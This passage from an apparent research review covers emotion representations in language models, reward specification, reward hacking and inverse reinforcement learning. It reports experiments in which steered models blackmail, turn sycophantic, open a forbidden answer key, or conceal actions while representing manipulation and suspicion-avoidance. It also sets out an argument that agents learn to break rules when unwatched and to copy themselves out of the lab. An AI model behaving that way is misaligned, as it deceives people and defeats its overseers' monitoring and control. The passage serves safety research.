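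Other emotions had less regular effects. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot of it led the model to expose the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. Making the model less nervous also increased blackmail, apparently because it had fewer scruples.

Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Subtracting them reduced the sycophancy but made Claude harsher. In one example, a user was frightened because their paintings seemed to predict disasters. Without steering, Claude suggested testing this by making a dated painting and sealing it with a witness. With "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, it advised the user to stop fearing their gift and paint hopeful scenes.

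Peiris notes that in Claude Mythos Preview, adding pleasant emotions increased destructive actions, such as those that might damage a user's files, and adding unpleasant ones reduced them. Whether an emotion is pleasant therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether it makes a model safer.

### Emotions without a lasting mood

Claude's emotion vectors change with the text the model is reading or writing, whereas a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector rises while the model reads Kyle's email begging a colleague to keep the affair quiet. The vector is high again when the model reasons that it has seven minutes left, and drops when the model returns to ordinary email. The same vector represents Kyle's desperation at one point and the assistant's at another.

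Sofroniew and colleagues examined this with eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would have. They took readings at the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. The readings at the colon correlated more strongly with the readings in the reply (0.87) than those at the end of the message did (0.59). By the colon, the model has switched from the user's emotion to the one it is about to express.

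The team found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other party. Both sets work the same way whether the speaker is the user, the assistant or a character with an invented name, and the team found no directions specific to Claude.

They also searched for a hidden mood by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters conceal an emotion or talk about something else. Depending on the type of dialogue, it picked the right emotion from 15 options 39% to 83% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspect it learned quirks of its training data.

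A model might still act as though it had a mood, because it can draw on earlier text each time it writes a new token. A long record of failed attempts could produce desperation repeatedly, without any state lasting in between. When Jhaveri and colleagues rejected Gemma's answers, its replies became frustrated. The frustration almost vanished after one neutral message, but the model continued to report more negative feelings than usual on a questionnaire.

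### The objection from human text

A sceptic can say that none of this is surprising. Claude learned from text by people, who often write about emotions, so it has a concept of desperation just as it has a concept of ice cream. The vectors came from stories about invented characters, and they need not represent how the model evaluates its own situation.

Sofroniew and colleagues accept most of this. They think the model acquired the vectors in pretraining, and they found broadly similar readings and preferences in the base and finished models, except that the finished model showed a weaker preference for unsafe tasks. They answer that the assistant is also a character, so whatever the model uses to work out what characters do will also affect what the assistant does. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares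 the model to a method actor.

The steering results support this answer as far as behaviour is concerned. Steering with a concept can move the rate of blackmail from 0% to 72%, so the concept does more than label things the model reads about. But descriptions can influence choices too, as "cold" could in the example of the soup. Perhaps the added vector gives the model the information that the assistant is a desperate character, and the model then writes what such characters do in fiction. That would make the vector dangerous, but it wouldn't show that the model had judged anything to be bad for its own goals.

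A revaluation test could help show whether the "desperate" reading reflects an appraisal. A researcher could ask an agent to demonstrate that a set of tests is impossible to pass, so that each failure advances the agent's goal. If the reading reflects an appraisal, it should stay low as the tests fail. If it rises anyway, it probably reflects what failing tests usually mean in human writing.

Peiris proposes another alternative, that the model represents situations, such as an agent's options narrowing. The emotion vectors would then capture only the part of the representation that people describe in emotional language. This would explain why steering with the "desperate" vector can make the model cheat without producing desperate-sounding text. It would also explain why adding either the "paranoid" emotion vector or the "perfectionist" trait vector makes Mythos Preview more careful.

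The two accounts are closer than Peiris suggests, because having few options left is something people appraise. One of Peiris's examples also seems weak. While Mythos Preview was trying to prove something unprovable, the readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a worthless proof. Peiris considers this odd for an emotion, since the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong, because appraisals depend on what the person believes.

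Peiris's argument about monitoring is stronger. Anthropic used tools other than emotion probes to analyse episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing, and found representations of strategic manipulation and of avoiding suspicion. Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on the same transcripts to check whether their readings stay flat. If they do, a monitor that tracks desperation would miss such episodes.

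How much a model relies on these vectors probably depends on the task. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models that were classifying tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they removed random directions with a matched effect on the activations. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points and not statistically significant. Zare argues that an emotion should also coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act, and that changes in a few behaviours do not show this.

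Most of the evidence comes from steering, so it matters whether ordinary events have similar effects. Jhaveri and colleagues rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers seven times and then gave it a chance to misbehave. It misbehaved 65% of the time, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. Probes for frustration and desperation predicted the misbehaviour even after the researchers controlled for the number of rejections. Gemma may be unusual, since *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) found strong negative emotion in over 70% of Gemma's eight-turn conversations, but in under 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

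When Jhaveri and colleagues steered Gemma towards desperation without rejecting its answers, misbehaviour fell by 4 percentage points, as it did when they steered in a random direction. They used weak steering, so this is only weak evidence against the results in Claude. But it leaves open the possibility that, in Gemma, a history of failure separately causes both the desperation and the rule-breaking.

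## Specifying what an agent should value

Developers who want an agent to value the right things have to write a reward that captures what people want, and then produce an agent whose own evaluations match that reward. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a failure at the first task outer misalignment and a failure at the second inner misalignment. Outer misalignment occurred in a boat-racing game whose designers gave the agent points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle back to the same targets instead of finishing laps. CoinRun is an example of inner misalignment, because the reward was correct but the agent still ran past the coin.

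### Goals that no reward can express

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this by starting with a goal and looking for a reward that expresses it. In one version, the goal is a set of acceptable policies, and the reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse. The reward must also be *Markov*, meaning that it depends on the current step and not on earlier events. They proved that for some goals no such reward exists.

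The main example is an agent that must take different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state. Suppose a robot paints two doors, one after the other, and the owner wants them to be different colours but doesn't mind which is which. The state is only the door in front of the robot. Let a and b be the rewards for painting the first door red and blue, and c and d the same rewards for the second door.

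| First door | Second door | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | a + d |
| Blue | Red | Yes | b + c |
| Red | Red | No | a + c |
| Blue | Blue | No | b + d |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earn 10, the unacceptable ones earn 20 between them, so one can earn less than 10 only if the other earns more. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes both unacceptable ones optimal too.

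The designer can solve the problem by including the colour of the first door in the state and giving a reward of 1 for painting the second door the other colour. So the difficulty comes partly from how the designer describes the robot's situation.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and nearly always found that some sets had no suitable reward. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the less often a suitable reward existed. They also proved that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know in advance where the agent will be used.

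### The conditions for a reward to exist

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a suitable reward exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who can't compare justice with mercy at all would fail this condition.
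- **Transitivity.** The preferences contain no cycles.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same experience to the start of two possible futures can shrink the difference in value between them or leave it unchanged, but can't reverse it.

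The first four come from the standard theory of rational choice and already guarantee a utility for every history. The fifth lets the designer split that utility into rewards for single steps:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is one step, h is the history that follows it, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. The door owner's preferences break the fifth condition, because the better second door is blue after a red first door and red after a blue one. No discount between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference.

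Many ordinary instructions break the independence condition. Suppose a delivery company tells its robot to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping the risk of an accident at or below 1%. A fast route delivers 10 parcels with a 2% risk, and a slow route delivers 6 with a 1% risk, so the company prefers the slow route. But if a coin toss determines whether the robot goes out or stays at the depot, where it makes no deliveries and has no risk of an accident, the fast route averages 5 parcels with a 1% risk and the slow route averages 3 with a 0.5% risk. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers the fast route. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that maximising one quantity within a limit on another doesn't always fit their conditions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines other classes of goal, including those with several objectives and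 those that involve attitudes to risk.

These limits probably matter less for language models than for the robots in the examples. A language model's state is the whole text so far, so a reward for a finished answer can depend on any part of that text. Developers still have to choose which answers get high scores, and most practical problems start with that choice.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

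Nobody can write down everything people want, so developers use a *proxy*, a simpler reward that stands in for it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when improving the proxy score could lower the true reward, which measures what people actually want. They call a proxy *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

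Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while their true rewards are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, with nothing in between, because leaving out the kitchen can then produce ties but never reverses the true order.

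That safety is lost if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic 90% of the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, has a proxy score and a true score of 0.9. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true score of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, once random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The same holds when only policies that already score well on the proxy are considered. Some imperfect proxies are unhackable if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, but language models choose tokens at random and don't have such a list.

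A reward for a narrow task therefore can't safely substitute for people's broader values. However, a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy reward might rank a policy too low if it solved climate change but washed dishes badly, but this doesn't matter because the robot would never learn that policy. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment.

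*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition of reward hacking. It starts with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy, so an imperfect proxy can still avoid hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that its corrected proxies do so. The penalty in RLHF for moving too far from the original model serves a related purpose by limiting how strongly training can optimise a flawed reward.

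### What reward models score highly

For language models, the proxy is often a reward model, which researchers can inspect directly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open-source reward models that ranked highly on a standard benchmark the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

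Models trained for similar purposes gave quite different rankings, even two that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The version built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. Their lowest scores differed even more. The Gemma version mostly penalised slurs and words for violence, while the Llama version mostly penalised fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary names for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these names appear disproportionately often in the unsafe answers that raters reject, so the models learn to penalise the names themselves.

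The wording of the question also mattered. Some answers, including "depends", scored well as both the best and the worst thing ever, so asking for the worst did not simply reverse the models' rankings. More common words also tended to score higher, for some models even after the researchers accounted for how positive the words were.

The team compared the models with people using data from a website where about 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. On average, two reward models put a pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time. A model and the human ranking agreed about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Out of more than 7,000 items, people ranked "Universe" first, and the models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" was around 200th in the human ranking and around 6,600th in the models'. Some disagreement is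 expected, because the website's visitors do not represent the public and a one-word answer is an odd thing to score. But the models' low scores for minority groups would be hard to defend as anyone's considered preference.

Some of the differences come from the language model a reward model is built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. In one run, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many did not close the gap between either family and models built on Qwen. The Llama and Gemma models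 showed the same contrast before any preference training, so a reward model trained on excellent preference data still inherits some values from pretraining.

### Treating means as ends

Preference data also don't show whether people value something for itself or as a means to something else. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them only to stay healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even slightly confusing means with ends in a reward can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

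Their example has three states, which can be called waiting, preparing and succeeding. The true rewards are 0 for each step of waiting, −1 for preparing and a large number, M, for succeeding. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state rarely manages to. Once preparing, it can stay there or move on to succeeding, and after succeeding it goes back to waiting.

Take M = 100 and a 1% chance of getting from waiting to preparing. A full round then takes 102 steps on average (100 waiting, 1 preparing and 1 succeeding) and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best any policy can do. Preparing has a very high value because the agent has finished the long wait and is one step from success. Now suppose the proxy is a mixture of 97% true reward and 3% value.

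| State | True reward | Value, relative to waiting | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Succeeding | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

An agent that maximises the proxy never finishes preparing, even though the proxy looks almost perfect and success still earns over 50 times as much as a step of preparing. Preparing forever earns 1.9 per step on the proxy, while completing the rounds earns only about 1.0. The agent's true reward is −1 at every step, the lowest average possible.

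Standard reward learning can produce a far worse mixture than 3%. People choose between pairs of short clips, and the reward is fitted as if they chose the clip with more reward in it, although they also care about where a clip leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people take this into account, and the clips show single steps that together link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In the example above, preparing would score almost as highly as succeeding.

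Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. In a 2018 study, an agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns its reward from professional transcripts. If the reward is high whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, the therapist could keep repeating one-minute exercises without ever curing anyone. A reward for taking steps towards being shut down could likewise give an agent a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

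They prove theorems about severe misalignment only for the three-state example, but they identify two features that make an environment risky: success is hard to repeat, and some unrewarding step on the way to it is easy to repeat. Rewarding progress isn't always harmful, since a well-known method from 1999 does so without changing the ranking of policies. Learned rewards aren't guaranteed to preserve that ranking.

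### Honesty and not getting caught

A developer might fix all of these problems and still be unable to reward honesty itself. Byrnes calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on what the agent visibly does and on the state of the world, and he thinks this describes nearly every reward in the research literature, including those for language models. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he points out that a penalty for lying, which sounds sensible, is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds dangerous, because the reward function can only respond to lies it detects.

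His argument, which he sets out more fully in *Reward Function Design*, runs as follows:

1. A behaviourist reward penalises a lie or a theft only if the training process detects it.
2. A capable agent will sometimes break the rules undetected, at first in small and deniable ways, and will benefit from it.
3. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever has led to reward, so the agent comes to regard breaking rules without getting caught as good.
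4. This attitude carries over to much larger opportunities, such as secretly copying itself out of the laboratory.
5. The agent will therefore behave well while it is watched and look for chances to do otherwise.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Suppose a successful lie would earn an extra point on each of 100 tasks, the developer checks 50 of them, and the agent can tell which. An agent that lies only on the unchecked tasks earns 50 more points than one that never lies. The reward therefore favours the agent that lies, even though its designer meant to reward honesty.

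One response is to check more often and disguise the checks. If the agent can't tell which tasks are checked, and a detected lie loses it 5 points, lying raises its expected score only when the chance of detection is below one in six. Good checks can therefore make honesty the better policy across most of training. But they do so by lowering the expected score from lying, and an agent that later encounters a setting with no checks has the same incentive to lie as before.

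Another response is that an agent might learn to be honest, since honesty earns as much as sneakiness wherever every lie is caught. Turner's argument that reward does not determine an agent's goal supports this. Byrnes replies that what the agent learns doesn't stay fixed, because as long as training continues, each time the agent gets away with a violation its desires shift further towards sneakiness. A developer could stop updating those desires early, before the agent has learned to exploit the reward. Byrnes thinks this could help, but that stopping all updates at a set time is too crude, and that the agent's values would then depend on the order in which it learned things.

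People seem to be a counterexample, because many of them behave decently when nobody is watching. Byrnes says he would refuse to press a button that destroyed a distant planet of happy aliens in return for a bubble tea for his spouse, even with a guarantee that nobody would ever know. He thinks this is because human social rewards are not behaviourist. The brain can produce reward in response to thoughts alone, so imagining how a friend would react gives a faint version of the friend's approval or disgust. An AI equivalent would need a reward that depends on the model's internal states, and Byrnes has no complete design for one.

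Byrnes's argument applies less directly to current language models, which learn much of their behaviour from human text, and he limits his claim about language models to future ones whose abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. One reader thought this exemption too generous to current methods, since pretraining only supplies possible behaviours and reinforcement learning selects among them. The o3 experiment gives this objection some support, because the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. But the model showed no sign of the long-term plotting in Byrnes's conclusion. His argument shows that a behaviourist reward can't rule out a sneaky agent, but makes a less convincing case that every such reward will eventually produce one.

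### The right reward and the wrong agent

The results on expressing goals and unhackable proxies concern which policies score best. Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside how a reward affects learning, so even a reward that expresses a goal perfectly may not produce an agent that values the goal.

The robot painter's designer, for example, now includes the first door's colour in the state and gives a reward of 1 whenever the second door is a different colour, which is exactly what the owner wants. But the first door happens to be red throughout training. One robot learns to paint the second door a different colour from the first, and another learns to paint it blue. Both earn the full reward every time, so training doesn't correct either of them. When a customer later asks for a blue first door, the second robot paints both doors blue.

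This is goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun, and a better reward would not have prevented it. The designer would need a way to find out what each robot had learned to value before delivering it to the customer.

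## Inferring an agent's evaluations from behaviour and from activations

To find out which robot wants a blue second door and which wants two different colours, the designer can paint the first door blue and watch. This works because the designer has already thought of both possibilities and knows a situation where they lead to different behaviour. With an unfamiliar agent, the designer would have to work back from the behaviour to the evaluation.

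Engineers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. It starts from a policy and looks for a reward, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. In an early paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell set out to describe all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. There are always many, including a reward of 0 for everything, which makes every policy equally good.

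### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose an agent starts at A. It can quit for a reward of 0.5, or continue to B for a reward of 0 and then from B to the end for a reward of 1. With no discounting, it continues, because 0 + 1 is more than 0.5.

Now attach a number called a *potential*, Φ, to each state: 5 for B, and 0 for A and the end. *Shaping* adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

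new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

| Step | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 5 |
| B to the end | 1 | −4 |
| Quit at A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Going on still earns 1 in total (5 − 4) and quitting still earns 0.5, so the agent makes the same choice. But at B, the agent now has only a loss of 4 ahead of it, instead of the gain of 1 it had under the old reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. The only other change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies in every environment is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Shaping makes it harder to infer a reward from behaviour, because each choice of potential gives another reward that fits the behaviour equally well.

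Watching the agent learn may not reveal which rewards it receives either. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) compares a learner that receives shaped rewards with one that receives the original rewards but starts with different action values, based on the shaping potential. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

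As with utilities fitted to pairwise choices, only the differences between action values affect behaviour. An agent that splits its choices 73% to 27% when the action values are 2 and 1 would do the same if they were 102 and 101. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that raising the value of every option in a state equally does not change the agent's choices. A policy therefore shows which options the agent favours in a situation, but not how good the agent judges that situation to be.

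Even the size of the difference in value can't be inferred from choices without assuming how sensitive the agent is to it. An agent with a sensitivity of 1 and a value gap of 1 picks the better option 73% of the time, and so does an agent with a sensitivity of 0.1 and a gap of 10. Only the product of the two affects behaviour, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. An agent that always picks the best option reveals even less, because it would behave the same whether the values were 2 and 1 or 2 and 1.99. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more, provided the mistakes follow a known pattern.

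### What more data can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses what various kinds of evidence would leave undetermined about a reward function, even in unlimited amounts.

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The full policy of an agent that always acts optimally | Everything except which actions are best |
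| The full policy of an agent that picks better actions more often, in a known way | Shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| The exact return of every possible episode | Shaping with a potential of 0 at the start, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |

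The result in the last row is encouraging for RLHF, which also relies on comparisons, only if the chance of each answer depends on the reward in exactly the assumed way. People who also consider what might happen after a clip ends break that assumption, and Marklund and colleagues showed that the learned reward can then be mostly a value function.

Leftover ambiguity is often harmless if a researcher only wants a good policy for the same environment, because most of the reward functions that still fit the agent's behaviour will produce one. It can cause problems when the environment changes. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 1 and 1 average 1, and so do rewards of 100 and −98, so a researcher can't tell the two pairs apart from the agent's behaviour. If the second outcome later becomes certain, the action is worth 1 under the first pair and −98 under the second. Skalse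 and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on outcomes in this way, the old data may place no limit on what actions are worth wherever the outcome probabilities have changed.

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) raises the same problem for safety audits of language models, where two possible rewards can match throughout training but lead to very different behaviour afterwards. Observing an agent in several environments or changing its beliefs, as the contrastive belief experiment did, narrows the possible rewards. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain a language model's behaviour, and uses the distribution's width to measure the remaining uncertainty.

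### Separating goals from mistakes

These results assume that the researcher knows how the agent gets from its reward to its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward, R, and a *planner*, p, which stands for everything that turns the reward into a policy, including biases and errors:

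π = p(R)

The researcher observes only π. Consider the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level. At least five accounts fit what it does:

- It wants to reach the wall and is good at getting there.
- It wants the coin but can't recognise one that is away from the wall.
- It wants nothing and runs right by reflex.
- It wants to do exactly what it does, at every step, and always succeeds.
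- It wants to avoid the wall and gets every decision backwards.

More levels would not settle the matter, because someone could fill in the details of each account to match whatever the agent did there.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and argue that it doesn't help:

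1. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The reflex account consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, and so does the account on which the agent wants to do whatever it does. They are therefore among the simplest.
3. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so the backwards account is about as simple as the account it reverses.
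4. A sensible account of a person also has to describe that person's biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such differences, which makes it longer than the reflex account.

The first three steps hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short. The fourth is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. If they are right, a preference for simplicity would lead a researcher towards the accounts that nobody takes seriously.

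They conclude that inferring goals requires *normative assumptions* about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and that observation can't supply these assumptions. People must already share many of them, since they constantly judge what others want and where others went wrong, and their judgments often agree.

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) infers values from behaviour using an explicit model of the planner. Murthy and colleagues told language models about someone who had baked a cake and asked a speaker how it tasted. The prompt gave the speaker's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the models picked one of eight remarks for the speaker to make, such as calling the cake "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues assumed that a speaker weighs being informative, being kind and appearing to strike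 a certain balance between the two, and usually picks the remark that scores best overall. They then estimated the three weights from the models' choices.

Models that reasoned before answering put more weight on information than on kindness, and instructions to be kind or informative shifted the weights as expected. The fitted weights also predicted held-out answers with half the average squared error of randomly chosen weights. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that if the assumed planner is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's own. If a model picks "not amazing" only because reviewers often write it, the method would still produce weights, but they wouldn't describe any trade-off the model makes.

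### Rewards in a model's own probabilities

For a language model trained on preferences, there is a formula that connects reward to behaviour. If RLHF finds the best possible policy under its penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀, then

π(answer) = π₀(answer) × exp(r / β) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward that DPO uses implicitly:

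r = β log(π / π₀) + β log Z

Anyone with both models can compute the first term. The second depends only on the prompt and can't be determined from the probabilities. It cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so DPO can ignore it, but it doesn't cancel when we compare answers to different prompts.

For example, suppose β is 1 and the original model gives each of two possible answers a probability of 50%. The two answers have rewards of 5 and 4 for a birthday poem, and −5 and −6 for a question the model can't answer well. In both cases, training moves the probabilities to 73% and 27%, so the first term is 0.38 for the better answer and −0.62 for the worse one. The rewards are ten points higher for the poem than for the question, but the probabilities don't reflect this difference.

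Some recent work looks for a reward without using an original model for comparison. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports a finding that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model. The method treats the model's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities, as action values. *LC-ERD* (2026) uses this idea to recover a reward for each token. With no discount and the simplest settings, the calculation is

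V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

The sum in the first line covers every possible next token. Suppose a token has a logit of 2, and after it the model has only two possible continuations, each with a logit of 0. Then V(s′) is log 2, or 0.69, and the token's reward is 1.31. Adding 100 to both of the later logits would leave the model's output probabilities unchanged but lower the token's reward to −98.69. This is another example of shaping. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) recovers token-level rewards from models trained on demonstrations, and acknowledges that the reward is unique only up to shaping.

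Adding up the rewards for a whole answer removes most of this ambiguity, because each V(s′) cancels with a term in the next step's reward. If the value after the last token is 0, the total is the logarithm of the answer's probability plus a number that depends only on the prompt. The recovered reward therefore ranks complete answers to a prompt by how likely the model is to write them.

That ranking may be useful for training, since good answers are often likely ones, but calling it the model's reward is an interpretation. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the proof assumes that the training text consists of demonstrations by near-optimal experts. But pretraining text also includes lies, arguments and wrong homework answers, so a model can learn to predict a bad essay accurately without rating it highly.

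### What activations can settle

Activations can reveal the absolute level of value, which a policy's choice probabilities leave out. A model might choose its next step with the same 73% and 27% probabilities in two situations, while a probe for eventual success gives 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. A critic that had learned the rewards in the example with A and B would output 1 at B under the old reward and −4 under the new one.

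What a probe's reading means depends on the labels researchers used to train it. Xu and colleagues labelled answers as right or wrong, so their probe predicts whether an answer will be correct. If a model were trained to score well with a grader who rewards something else, its forecast of correctness would be information about its situation rather than its evaluation of the answer.

Activations can also help distinguish an agent's goals from its mistakes. For the CoinRun agent, a researcher could train a probe for the coin's position and test it on levels where the coin has moved. If the probe finds the coin in its new place and the agent still runs past it, the agent probably isn't failing to detect the coin. If changing some internal evaluation makes the agent turn back, that is evidence against the reflex account as well.

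The account on which the agent pursues what it evaluates as bad is harder to exclude. If a network computes a number for each option and picks the option with the highest number, that number could be read as how good the agent evaluates the option to be, or as how bad. Both readings fit the same computation. Choosing between them requires assuming that an agent generally pursues what it evaluates as good, which is close to Butlin's output condition for valenced experience. Few people would reject this assumption, but it doesn't come from the activations.

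### New problems with internal evidence

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use to make its choices, as may be true of the preference vector in Qwen. Different probes can also fit the same data. Suppose two features, a and b, are always equal in the training tasks, perhaps because the model prefers exactly the tasks that are familiar to it. A probe that reads a, one that reads b and one that reads their average all fit perfectly. On a new task with a = 1 and b = −1, they give 1, −1 and 0. Rewards that match in training pose the same problem, but here it concerns directions in the activations.

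Gilg and colleagues claim that each model has a preference vector, but not that it has only one. To see how much the vector in Gemma depended on their choice of tasks, they rebuilt it five times, leaving out a different one of their five datasets each time. The new vectors' cosines with the original ranged from 0.705 to 0.959. A cosine of 0.705 means an angle of about 45 degrees. Two unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the rebuilt vectors are clearly related to the original, but they could give quite different readings on unfamiliar tasks.

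The active persona affects what steering along a direction does, as well as what the direction measures. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma upwards along the preference vector during open-ended conversations, the evil persona became more evil, while the default assistant showed no measurable increase in evil behaviour. They point out that this dependence on persona could be a problem for deception probes. Researchers train such a probe on text written in some set of personas, and a model that deceives people in deployment might be enacting a persona outside that set.

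Another weakness of steering is that it can put a model into states that ordinary use never produces. Jhaveri and colleagues describe an experiment by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg that steered models along a "pain direction". Harmful choices rose from 0–4% to 25–75%, even though the harmful option offered the models nothing, and a fear vector of the same size had no such effect. But when the researchers raised readings along the pain direction with text instead of steering, the models never took the harmful option. The direction can evidently cause harmful choices, but the steering results don't show that it does so in ordinary use. It would help to compare how far steering moves activations along a direction with how far they normally vary along it.

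### Fitting the measure to the model

More broadly, *Position* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that current measurements of AI welfare are "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of indifferent to the truth. It objects that developers control both the system and the tests, but leaves open whether AI systems could have morally relevant inner states.

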